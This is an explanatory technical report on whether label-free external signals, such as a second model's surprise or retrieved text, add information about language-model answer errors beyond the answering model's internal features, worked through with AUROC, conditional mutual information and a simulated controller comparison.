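# Do label-free external priors reveal language model errors that internal features miss?

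## What is a label-free external prior, and what would it have to add?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of these answers are wrong, and the wrong ones often read as fluently as the right ones. Error detection, which much of the literature calls hallucination detection, is the task of estimating whether an answer is correct when the correct answer isn't available. Most detectors use signals from the answering model itself, such as the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in its answer. Others use an external signal, such as one computed by running a second model on the answer.

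*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives a small example of the second approach. Asked which year the United States entered the Second World War, Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B answers 1942 with high confidence. The correct year is 1941. Gorbett and Jana then pass the question and answer through Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model of about the same size, which computes the probability of each token in the answer without generating any text. Qwen gives "1942" a low probability. This is called high surprise, and it serves as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

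Llama's output probabilities did not indicate the error, but the intermediate steps of its computation may well have differed from those that produce a correct date. A small classifier that reads those steps might have flagged the answer by itself. If so, the low probability Qwen assigned to the answer was an accurate signal but a redundant one, at least for anyone able to read Llama's internals. An outside signal must therefore be tested for whether it carries information about correctness that the first model's internals do not.

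### Errors, hallucinations and correctness

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which are one special case of the errors that language models make. A misspelled word, for example, is an error but hardly a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. Other authors use the word for text that lacks support in the prompt or in the training data, whether or not it is false. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to unify the competing definitions by defining a hallucination as an inaccurate model of some world that becomes visible to the user. They favour this definition because it requires anyone building a test to name the reference "world", such as a knowledge base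 or a document to be summarised.

The choice of reference changes the verdicts. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) points out that a sentence in a summary can be true but unsupported by the source, or faithful to a source that is wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prefers the term "error detection" because "hallucination" means different things in different fields, and this report follows that usage. Correctness means whether an output is right (1) or wrong (0) when judged against a reference answer, and a label is that verdict on one output.

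In practice, the judge is often another language model. OpenHalDet (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to compare each response with reference answers and label it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, then excludes the abstentions. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) uses the same judge with reference answers written by people. These labels can be wrong, and their errors affect every measurement of a detector that relies on them.

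### Internal features and external priors

An internal feature is anything computed from the answering model. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in stages how text passes through a model, and the main kinds of internal feature follow those stages. The model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each token draws on the other tokens in view, and one feature computed from them is the share of attention that goes to earlier text. Each layer also produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers that later layers build on. At the end, the model turns its last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Features computed from these probabilities include the lowest probability given to any token in the answer and the entropy, which is high when the probability spreads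 over many alternatives.

Researchers cannot read hidden states by eye, so they usually train a small classifier called a hidden-state probe. It is trained on hidden states from answers already marked right or wrong, and it predicts whether new answers are correct.

Agreement among samples is also internal. One asks the same model the same question several times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and checks whether the answers match. The answers to the birthday question would fail this check. The check does not detect what Tan and colleagues call self-consistent errors, wrong answers that the model repeats with the same meaning every time. They drew 15 extra samples per question and counted an error as self-consistent only when all 15 were equivalent to the original answer.

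An external prior is a signal about correctness that comes from outside the answering model's features. It may be:

- the reaction of a second model, the verifier, to the question or the answer;
- a count of how often the relevant names or facts occur in the training corpus;
- text that a search system retrieves;
- text that software reads off an image, when the question is about an image.

"Prior" is used loosely here, since the signal need not be a Bayesian probability. The term follows Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), whose paper *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* covers systems that decide whether to answer, look something up, hand over to a stronger model or abstain. Their most elaborate design contains a gate, a fixed rule that follows the external prior when the prior's confidence is high and otherwise passes the case to a fallback, which does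 not receive the prior.

This definition groups signals differently from some familiar categories. Miyazato and colleagues sort detectors into output-based, knowledge-based and representation-based ones, with token probabilities and sampling agreement in the output-based group. Both are internal by the definition above, because the answering model produces them. A verifier's hidden states are external, even though a probe reads them the same way it reads the answering model's. Jiang and colleagues have an action called "retrieve", in which the model describes the scene or the key facts in its own words before answering. Despite its name, this step is internal, because it uses no outside document and, as they note, draws only on what the model already had.

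An external prior doesn't necessarily contain information that the model lacks. A model learns from its training corpus, so its hidden states may already reflect how often a fact appeared there, and counting those appearances could then add nothing new.

### Where labels come in

A signal is label-free if computing it for a new output doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Fitting a detector to the signal and testing the result may still require labels.

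Tan and colleagues' detector takes only a question and a model's response as input, so reading its signals requires no labels. But they needed labels to train one probe on the answering model's hidden states and another on a verifier's. They needed more labels to weight the two probes, trying 21 weights and keeping the one that did best on held-out validation data. They also needed labels to evaluate the detector.

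Gorbett and Jana use far fewer labels. They use the verifier's surprise without any training and need labels only for the test. Anyone who wants to act on the score still has to choose a cut-off. They can withhold the most surprising tenth of the answers without labels, but they need labels to let through at most one error in twenty. According to Belikova and Rykov, prompted judges and sampling methods may need no detector training, uncertainty scores typically need a calibrated threshold, probes need a modest labelled set, and fine-tuned detectors need a much larger one. Extra supervision often improves accuracy on familiar data but makes a detector less portable to other models and domains.

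Testing always takes labels. There is no way to show that a signal tracks correctness without some answers whose correctness is known.

A signal based on notes that explain the right answers would fail the reading requirement. Suppose every question in a benchmark comes with such a note, and the note for the war question mentions the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. A simple check could flag any model answer that does not appear in the note. It would flag "1942", and it would do very well across the whole benchmark, but only because the label has leaked into the signal. The check would not work on a new question until a person who knows the answer wrote a note, and by then the detector would be unnecessary. In a visual question set, Jiang and colleagues found that explanations people had written to justify the correct answers predicted correctness well, but ruled them out as "not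 deployable".

An encyclopedia page with the same sentence about Pearl Harbor does qualify, provided that a search system found it from the question or the model's answer. Whether a signal qualifies depends on how it was obtained, so a retrieved page can contain the correct answer, as good ones often do, and still qualify.

### AUROC, and two ways for a signal to be useful

The standard score for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

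This example uses five invented answers, two wrong and three right. An internal detector gives each a suspicion score. The table also lists two external signals, P and Q, discussed below.

| Answer | Verdict | Internal score | Signal P | Signal Q | Internal + Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| B | wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| C | right | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
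| D | right | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| E | right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six wrong-right pairs. On the internal score, A ranks above all three right answers, and B ranks above D and E but below C. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to put a cut-off or mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error.

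Signal P also has an AUROC of 0.83, because it is the internal score multiplied by two, so it adds no information to that score. Signal Q is worse by itself, with four of the six pairs in the correct order. But it is high for B, the wrong answer that the internal score underrated, and low for C, the right answer that the internal score overrated. Adding Q to the internal score puts all six pairs in the correct order.

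Standalone performance is how well a signal predicts correctness when used alone. P has an AUROC of 0.83 and Q has 0.67. Added information is what a signal reveals about correctness once the internal features are known (formally, a conditional mutual information), and P adds none. Almost all of what follows depends on this distinction, because a high standalone AUROC is easy to report and to mistake for added information.

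Real results show the same gap on a smaller scale. Tan and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, in a set where every wrong answer was a self-consistent error. A probe on Qwen's own hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.8250. Of two small verifiers used alone, one from the Qwen family scored 0.8129 and one from the Llama family scored 0.8125, both below the probe. Combined with the probe, the Qwen verifier raised the score to 0.8357 and the Llama verifier raised it to 0.8453. The differences are small, and one comparison on one dataset is weak evidence, but the standalone scores did not indicate which verifier would help more.

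Even when an external prior improves on a single probe, part of the gain could come from information that was already inside the model and that the probe failed to extract. Miyazato and colleagues used no outside signal, but combined many detectors that read different layers and attention heads of the same model. This alone raised AUROC in most of their tests. In one test, an ensemble on hidden states reached 0.860, against 0.817 for an earlier probe that reads a single layer.

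### Internal for whom?

What counts as already known depends on the level of access to the model. Researchers distinguish three levels, and Li and colleagues compared detectors at each one on the same responses. The AUROC figures below are averages over their question-answering sets for Llama-3.1-8B.

With black-box access, a user sees only the model's text. The user can ask the model how confident it is, which scored 0.685, or sample several answers and check their agreement, which scored 0.737 with the better of the two checks built on SelfCheckGPT. Gray-box access adds token probabilities. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer was under the model that wrote it, scored 0.760. White-box access adds hidden states and attention weights, and a hidden-state probe scored 0.810. The best score rose with each level of access, but more access did not guarantee a better score. CCS,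 another white-box method, scored 0.555 on the same sets, well below asking the model for its confidence.

Many users can't choose their level of access to a model. Companies that keep their models closed provide access through an API (a programming interface) and decide what it returns. The hidden-state detector in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), for instance, does not directly apply to an API that returns only text or token probabilities. Papers differ on how widely available token probabilities are. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) describes them as "commonly exposed" by commercial APIs, while *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) says many commercial APIs expose them "only intermittently".

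One workaround is to run the closed model's text through an open model and read the open model's hidden states instead. Belikova and Rykov warn against treating this as equivalent to direct access, because it replaces one model's signal with another's. In this report's terms, a user who does this is using an external prior rather than internal features.

A prior can therefore add a lot for one user and nothing for another. Even if a probe on Llama's hidden states would have revealed the same thing as the low probability Qwen gives "1942", that probability is new information to someone who sees only Llama's text. Gorbett and Jana compare their signal with the first model's entropy, its perplexity and the agreement among its samples, but not with its hidden states, and they score each signal separately. Their comparison suits a gray-box user who must pick one signal. But Llama-3-8B is an open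 model, so anyone who runs it can read its hidden states, and for that user the comparison lacks the most important baseline.

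## When can an external prior add information in principle?

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong and 700 are right. A simple internal detector uses the model's features to flag likely errors. It flags 70% of the wrong answers (210) and 20% of the right ones (140). Of the 350 flagged answers, 210 are wrong, so the chance of error in a flagged answer is 0.60. Of the 650 unflagged answers, 90 are wrong, a chance of 0.14. These invented figures are enough to calculate exactly what an external prior would add.

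Prior A flags exactly the answers that set off the alarm. It might be a detector that another team built and that relies on the same evidence. It does well alone, with an AUROC of 0.75, but adds no information beyond the alarm.

Prior B flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, which gives it a lower AUROC of 0.70. Its flags are independent of the alarm given correctness, so these rates are the same for answers that set off the alarm and answers that didn't. The 1,000 answers then divide as follows.

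| Alarm | Flag from B | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 126 | 28 | 0.82 |
| yes | no | 84 | 112 | 0.43 |
| no | yes | 54 | 112 | 0.33 |
| no | no | 36 | 448 | 0.07 |

After an alarm, a flag from B raises the chance of error from 0.60 to 0.82, and the lack of a flag lowers it to 0.43. Without an alarm, a flag raises the chance from 0.14 to 0.33.

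### Conditional mutual information

Let Y denote correctness, X the internal features (here just the alarm), and Z the external prior. Information theory measures uncertainty about Y by its entropy, in bits. If the chance of error is p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 0 when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong.

Without the alarm, p is 0.30 for every answer and the entropy is 0.881 bits. Consulting the alarm lowers the average entropy across answers to 0.717 bits. The difference, 0.164 bits, is the mutual information between correctness and the alarm, written I(Y;X).

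Conditional mutual information is the further fall when Z joins X:

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains given X, and H(Y|X,Z) is what remains given both. For prior A the two are equal, so A adds 0 bits. Prior B brings the remaining entropy down from 0.717 to 0.634 bits, so it adds 0.083. The chain rule states that the total is the sum of the steps:

I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X)

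For B this reads 0.247 = 0.164 + 0.083.

These are averages, and B's signal can leave the user less certain about a particular answer. For example, when B flags an answer that didn't set off the alarm, the chance of error rises from 0.14 to one third, which is closer to 0.5. Conditional mutual information is never negative because, across all answers, the gains in certainty are at least as large as the losses.

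Log loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a yes-or-no outcome under log loss, the value of a signal to an ideal forecaster equals its mutual information with the outcome. By the chain rule, B would lower the average log loss of an ideal forecaster who was already using the alarm by 0.083 bits.

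### Signals computed from the internal features

If Z is computed from X alone, it adds no information about Y once X is known, so I(Y;Z|X) = 0. This holds even if the computation is complicated or includes random noise, as long as the noise has no connection with correctness. The chain rule also works in the other order, giving I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z). Setting the two expansions equal gives I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;X|Z), which can't exceed I(Y;X). This is the data processing inequality, which means that processing a signal can lose information about correctness but can't create any.

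Suppose a noisy copy of the alarm randomly flags 84% of the answers with an alarm and 4% of the others. It flags 60% of the wrong answers (0.84 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.30) and 20% of the right ones (0.84 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80). These are the same rates as B's, so the noisy copy also has B's AUROC of 0.70 and standalone information of 0.108 bits. Yet it adds 0 bits to the alarm, while B adds 0.083. Testing the two priors without the alarm cannot distinguish them, however large the sample. The tester has to record the alarm and the flag for the same answers.

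A language model's stated confidence is a real example of such a processed signal. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a 2026 paper, describes it as a "partial, lossy readout" of a richer internal signal. The internal signal predicted whether a model would revise its answer with an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.901 for a combination of outward measures such as stated confidence and the answer's log-probability. Although the test predicted revision rather than correctness, the internal signal's advantage is consistent with the data processing inequality.

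Z can add information without being independent of X. I(Y;Z|X) > 0 requires only that, among answers with the same X, the chance of error sometimes differs with Z. Prior B meets this condition even though it is correlated with the alarm. It flags 44% of the answers with an alarm and 26% of the rest, because both signals depend on whether the answer is correct. Even a prior that copied the alarm on a random half of the answers and behaved like B on the other half would add some information. Independence is also not sufficient, since a coin toss is independent of X and adds nothing.

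It is harder to decide what to count as X. In Gorbett and Jana's method, Qwen's surprise is a fixed computation on the question and Llama's answer. If Llama's hidden states preserve the exact wording of both, the surprise is in principle a function of those states, so by the data processing inequality it adds no information to them. Neither would a count from a fixed training corpus. But this argument would rule out every prior. Whether "1942" is a right answer to the war question also follows from the wording, given the facts, so an ideal observer, who by definition knows how Y relates to every possible X, would have no uncertainty left for a prior to reduce.

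So the question only has a useful answer when X is smaller than the whole state of the model, such as an alarm or a probe's score. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a similar choice in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, a study of people working with AI. They measure what a signal could add to the decisions an agent has already made, rather than to everything the agent saw. A low value then means either that the signal is uninformative or that the agent has already used it. A high value can come from evidence that the agent saw but failed to use. Likewise, a prior can add a lot of information to a probe's score but none, strictly speaking, to the hidden states the probe reads, because a real classifier extracts only part of what its input contains. If a model's image processing blurs small print, however, no computation on its hidden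 states can restore the lost letters, and software that reads the original image may supply information that the hidden states lack.

### Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

A signal that is uninformative on its own can also become informative when combined with another. The standard example is the exclusive-or. Suppose that X and Z are independent fair coin tosses and an answer is wrong exactly when they differ. Half of the answers are wrong whatever the value of X, and the same is true for Z, so each alone has zero mutual information with correctness, Y. Together they determine Y, and I(Y;Z|X) is 1 bit. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it.

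In a less extreme case, a prior that can't predict errors by itself can still show which answers to trust the alarm on. Suppose prior C flags half of all answers, 150 of the wrong ones and 350 of the right ones. The chance of error is 0.30 with or without a flag, so C's AUROC is 0.50. Suppose also that the alarm sounds on every wrong answer and no right answer among those C flags, and on 40% of both kinds among the rest. The alarm still sounds on 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right answers overall. The subject of a question could serve as C if the model made errors equally often in two subjects and the detector worked in only one of them.

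| Prior | AUROC alone | AUROC with the alarm | Information alone (bits) | Added information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the exact copy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.164 | 0 |
| Noisy copy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.108 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.108 | 0.083 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.276 |

C performs worst on its own but adds the most, more than three times as much as B. Screening candidate priors by their individual AUROC would therefore discard C, and a gate that uses a prior only when that prior is confident by itself would never use it.

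Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a vocabulary for these cases. They split the total information I(Y;X,Z) into four parts: redundant information, which either signal supplies; information unique to X; information unique to Z; and synergistic information, which only the combination supplies. Each signal's standalone information is its unique part plus the redundant part. Subtracting X's share from the total leaves what Z adds:

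- I(Y;Z) = redundant + unique to Z
- I(Y;Z|X) = unique to Z + synergistic

Standalone information therefore overstates what a prior adds when redundancy exceeds synergy, and understates it when the reverse is true. Prior A is entirely redundant with the alarm. The information is entirely synergistic in the exclusive-or case and for C.

Prior B is harder to classify. Williams and Beer's own measure counts what B adds as synergy, even though it looks like unique information because B does not draw on the alarm. For each outcome, the measure finds how much information each signal gives and counts the smaller amount as redundant. The alarm gives more information than B about both wrong and right answers, so all 0.108 bits of B's standalone information count as redundant, and the 0.083 bits that B adds count as synergy.

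A rival definition gives the same result. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) defines unique information so that Z has it only if someone with Z alone would do better at some decision than someone with X alone. B has none by this definition, because someone with the alarm alone can run the lottery and reproduce B's hit rates.

Not everyone accepts these measures. Liardi and colleagues recount an early objection to the 2010 measure, which gives a full bit of redundancy for two independent bits and a target that lists both, although the two bits have nothing in common. They count at least 19 approaches since then, with no consensus, and some of the properties researchers want from a measure are mutually incompatible. The dispute matters less for error detection. The competing measures divide B's 0.083 bits differently between "unique" and "synergistic",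 but the sum is the conditional mutual information, which doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

### Information and better decisions

Suppose a user withholds every answer whose chance of error exceeds 0.5. This is the best rule when withholding a right answer is as bad as releasing a wrong one. A user who has only the alarm withholds all 350 answers that set it off. This leads to 230 mistakes, because 140 of the withheld answers are right and 90 of the released answers are wrong.

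Adding B changes the decision in only one of the four combinations. Answers with an alarm and no flag now have a 0.43 probability of error, so the user releases them. That group has 112 right answers and 84 wrong ones, so releasing them reduces the number of mistakes by 28, to 202. In the other three combinations, B changes the probability of error, sometimes by a lot, but not across 0.5.

A threshold of 0.4 suits a user for whom releasing an error is one and a half times as bad as withholding a right answer. At this threshold, B changes none of the user's decisions, because both kinds of answer with an alarm stay above it (0.82 and 0.43) and both kinds without one stay below it (0.33 and 0.07). B still adds 0.083 bits of information, but that information doesn't help this user.

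In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) worked out when one source of evidence is better than another for every decision. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called an experiment α more informative than an experiment β if, for every set of losses, any risk attainable with β is also attainable with α. This holds whenever adding noise to α's outcome, now called garbling, can reproduce β. Blackwell also proved the converse for problems with two possible states, such as error detection, where an answer is either right or wrong. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) noted that the two-state comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses.

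Discarding Z from the pair (X, Z) leaves X, so X is a garbling of the pair. An ideal decision-maker with both signals therefore does at least as well as one with X alone, at any threshold. But adding Z doesn't always help, and at a threshold of 0.4 B shows no gain.

The alarm is more informative than B in Blackwell's sense, because applying the lottery to the alarm produces a signal equivalent to B. A user who can have only one signal should therefore never prefer B, but B may still help a user who already has the alarm.

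A signal with more mutual information with the state doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a three-state problem where the signal with more mutual information yields an expected payoff of 3/8 and the one with less yields 1/2. Much of the first signal's information is about a state in which every action has a payoff of zero. Garbling a signal never increases its mutual information with the state, but a signal with less mutual information isn't necessarily a garbling of the one with more.

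A signal can also add more decision value than standalone tests suggest. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system that each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, independently given the disease. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires better than even odds, neither flag has any value alone, but the pair has considerable value. Measured in bits, a signal that is independent of another given the outcome never adds more information than it carries alone. B, for example, carries 0.108 bits alone and adds 0.083. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of added to standalone decision value can take any value from zero upwards. The ratio is close to zero for an AI system that reads the same X-ray as an expert, because it tells the expert almost nothing new, though it would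 be useful to a novice.

All these guarantees assume that the user knows the exact joint distribution of X, Z and Y. A user who mistook prior A for independent evidence would count the alarm twice and put the chance of error after an alarm at 0.84 instead of 0.60. Even a method that avoids this mistake has to estimate the distribution from a limited number of labelled answers. Jiang and colleagues find that this is why systems that adapt their action to each input don't always beat simpler ones, even under identical cross-validation. One quantity in their theory measures whether there are enough samples to make reliable decisions for each input, a requirement that doesn't apply to Blackwell's ideal decision-maker, who already knows the distribution.

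## What happens when a prior's informativeness is varied in a controlled experiment?

A detector can fail because it has too few labelled answers to learn from, or because its inputs don't contain the information it needs. These problems are hard to tell apart on real data, since nobody knows in advance how much information a prior contains. Jiang and colleagues separated them with a simulation in which they set the strength of the prior and the sample size independently.

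### Four classes of controller

The simulation compares controllers, which are rules that choose an action for each input, such as giving the model's answer or deferring to a stronger model. There are four classes:

- A fixed action treats every input the same way, for example by always giving the model's answer.
- A partition router sorts inputs into a few groups and chooses one action for each group.
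- An instance-level learned controller uses the features of each input to choose an action for that input.
- A prior-gated controller combines a gate on an external prior with a fallback from one of the simpler classes.

Each class contains all the simpler ones. For example, a partition router that gives every group the same action is a fixed action. With unlimited data, the best controller in a larger class is therefore at least as good as the best in a smaller one, but with limited data it can be worse. On four real benchmarks with no usable external prior, the fixed action did best on a spam-filtering set, the partition router on a set of logic problems, and the learned controller on two sets of questions about images.

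### The simulation

Each simulated input has internal features X, which are six numbers from one of four clusters. It also has a prior z, a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of X. Whether the model's answer is right depends on both:

log-odds of a correct answer = 1.6 · s(X) + k · z + b

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. s(X) is a weighted sum of the internal features, and b is a small group term, +0.3 in three clusters and −0.3 in the fourth. The experiment varies the strength k (z_strength in the paper). At k = 0 the prior is unrelated to correctness.

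Only the gated controller receives z. It gives the model's answer if z is above 1 and defers if z is below −1. In between, a logistic regression on X decides. The gate therefore decides about 32% of inputs from z alone. The regression decides the other 68% and is trained only on examples in that middle band.

The prior multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(kz). At z = 1.2, this factor is e^0.6 (about 1.8) when k is 0.5 and e^3 (about 20) when k is 2.5. The gate gives the model's answer in both cases because its rule depends on z and not on k. The table shows this for three invented answers.

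| Chance correct at z = 0 | Actual z | Gate's action | Chance correct if k = 0.5 | Chance correct if k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −1.2 | defer | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | answer | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 1.2 | answer | 0.31 | 0.83 |

All three actions look sensible with the strong prior. With the weak prior, the gate defers on an answer that is probably right (top row) and gives an answer that is probably wrong (bottom row), in both cases overriding internal evidence that was stronger than the prior.

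Jiang and colleagues tested every combination of five sample sizes (300, 600, 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800) and six strengths (0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0). They ran each of the 30 combinations with three random seeds and scored the controllers by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times with a different fifth held out each time.

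The learned controller, which takes only X as input, beat the gate in all ten combinations at strengths 0 and 0.5, but the gate won all 20 at strengths of 1.0 and above. At 4,800 samples, the gate's average loss (lower is better) fell from 0.264 at strength 0 to between 0.23 and 0.24 at strengths of 1.0 or more. The learned controller's loss rose from 0.23 to 0.30 between strengths 0 and 4. By linear interpolation, the two losses are equal at a strength of about 0.82.

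The same method won at every sample size. Because z is independent of X, no amount of training on X can recover it, so a learned controller with 4,800 samples compensated for the missing prior no better than one with 300. The gate's success at 300 samples is partly due to its design, which fixes the cut-offs in advance and treats high values of z as favourable. Someone using a real prior would need labelled answers even to establish whether high values are favourable.

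### Too few samples or too little information

Sample size matters much more in another result from the same paper, a threshold for how many labelled examples a learned controller needs before a test reliably shows whether it helps:

n = 2α(1 − α) log(2/δ) / (qβ²)

The formula applies to a controller that ranks answers by an internal score and withholds the least trusted fraction, q. Here α is the score's AUROC, β is how far α exceeds its break-even value, and δ is the accepted risk that the test indicates the wrong direction for the effect.

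The formula follows from how precisely a proportion can be estimated. Of n answers, nq fall in the withheld group, and the measured share of errors in that group has a standard deviation of at most about √(α(1 − α)/(nq)). To get the direction right with high probability, this standard deviation has to be small compared with the margin β. Solving for n and dropping a smaller term gives the threshold. Because β is squared, halving it quadruples the number of samples needed.

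The logic problems come from the FOLIO benchmark, which asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. Jiang and colleagues set a penalty of 1.55 for a wrong answer, 0.05 for a right one and 1.00 for an abstention. Abstaining therefore lowers the total penalty only if more than (1.00 − 0.05)/(1.55 − 0.05), or 63.3%, of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The internal score had an AUROC of 0.687, which leaves a margin β of about 0.053. With q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 1,898 samples, but FOLIO has 203.

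The learned controller did slightly worse on FOLIO than always giving the model's answer, with a loss of 0.7546 against 0.7520. This difference is smaller than the variation between random seeds. A partition router, which only had to find the best action for each of six groups, lowered the loss to 0.7195.

The threshold is approximate because it compares an AUROC with a share of errors, which are different quantities, and because the proof assumes that the share of errors in the withheld group exceeds break-even by at least β. It is also conservative, since in a separate simulation with 4,000 repetitions per setting, the measured effect had the right direction 95% of the time at between 43% and 69% of the required sample size. But FOLIO has only 11% of the required samples, so it is still too small.

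More data would help on FOLIO, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that a controller with this internal score could gain at most about 0.024 there, however many samples it had. A better score could raise that limit, but only by extracting more from the same features. More data can stabilise a detector, but it can't supply information that the detector's inputs lack, as they lacked z in the sweep.

### What the crossing point at 0.82 measures

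The prior adds information at every strength above 0, including 0.5, where the gate loses at every sample size. For answers that X leaves at even odds, a prior of strength 0.5 adds about 0.04 bits, roughly half of what prior B added to the alarm in the previous section. At strength 2.5 it adds about 0.41 bits. So 0.82 is the break-even point for this particular gate, and weaker priors are still informative.

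The gate needs a fairly strong prior to outperform the learned controller, because the prior has to make up for the loss added by overriding the internal evidence. At strength 0, where z is pure noise, the gate's loss was about 0.03 higher than the controller's. The gate decides 32% of the inputs, so the added loss is roughly 0.1 for each input it decides. A gate with stricter cut-offs would override the internal evidence less often and would match the controller's loss at a different strength.

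A controller that added k · z to the internal log-odds would avoid the problem, because a weak prior would then make only a small adjustment. With the right value of k, the controller would gain at any prior strength above 0, because some answers always lie close enough to the point where the best action changes that a small adjustment can move them across it.

No learned controller in the sweep received z, so the results can't separate the effect of having the prior from the effect of how the gate uses it. Adding z to the logistic regression's features would have isolated the value of access to the prior. That regression would closely match the formula that generated the data, so with enough samples it would probably beat the gate. In the same paper's A-OKVQA test, learned controllers that received the external channel still lost to a gate, but that channel came from notes explaining the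 correct answers.

In medical statistics, Austin and Steyerberg (2012) made the missing comparison in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*. They simulated groups of 1,000 patients whose log-odds of a bad outcome depended on an existing predictor and a new marker, in a formula much like the one above. They fitted one logistic regression without the marker and one with it, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of 1,040 settings with a continuous marker. Marker strength ran from about 0.22 to 1.61 on the scale used here, which covers the range in which the gate went from losing to winning. Stronger markers raised AUROC more, and all markers added less when the existing model was already accurate.

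This design has no equivalent of the 0.82 break-even point, because a regression can give a weak marker a small weight. But Austin and Steyerberg scored each model on the same patients they had fitted it to, so their simulation can't show the small loss on new patients that comes from estimating a weight for a useless marker.

They found the same dependence on the existing model in records of 8,635 patients with heart failure. Adding a doctor's note that the patient was frail raised the AUROC for predicting death within 30 days from 0.636 to 0.641 when the existing model used only age, but only from 0.753 to 0.754 when the existing model was a full risk score. An external prior could likewise look more useful than it is if it is tested against a weak internal baseline.

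The way the sweep varies strength also exaggerates the gap between the two controllers. The weight on s(X) stays at 1.6, so as k rises, correctness depends relatively less on X and the learned controller's task gets harder. Jiang and colleagues point out that its rising loss results from the design and is not a finding. Between strengths 0 and 4, the learned controller's loss rose by about 0.07, while the gate's fell by only about 0.03. Holding k fixed and adding noise to the gate's copy of z (garbling in Blackwell's sense) would make the prior less informative without affecting the learned controller.

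### Varying the overlap between prior and internal features

A real prior is rarely independent of the internal features. For example, a question about an obscure person may both raise a second model's surprisal and lower the first model's confidence. Jiang and colleagues say that assuming independence overstates the advantage a real prior would have, but they did not vary the overlap between the prior and the internal features in their simulation.

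A small change would do it. Rescale s(X) to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let

z = ρ · s(X) + √(1 − ρ²) · e

where e is fresh noise, independent of X, with the same mean and standard deviation. The correlation between the prior and the internal signal is then ρ. Substituting this into the formula for the log-odds gives a weight of 1.6 + kρ on s(X) and k√(1 − ρ²) on e. Only e is new to someone who already has X.

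At k = 1 and ρ = 0, each unit of z raises the log-odds by 1.0, all of it from new information. At ρ = 0.8, each unit of z is associated with an average rise of 2.28 (ignoring b), so the prior looks more than twice as strong when tested alone, but the weight on the new part falls to 0.6. Increasing the overlap therefore improves the prior's standalone performance while reducing the information it adds.

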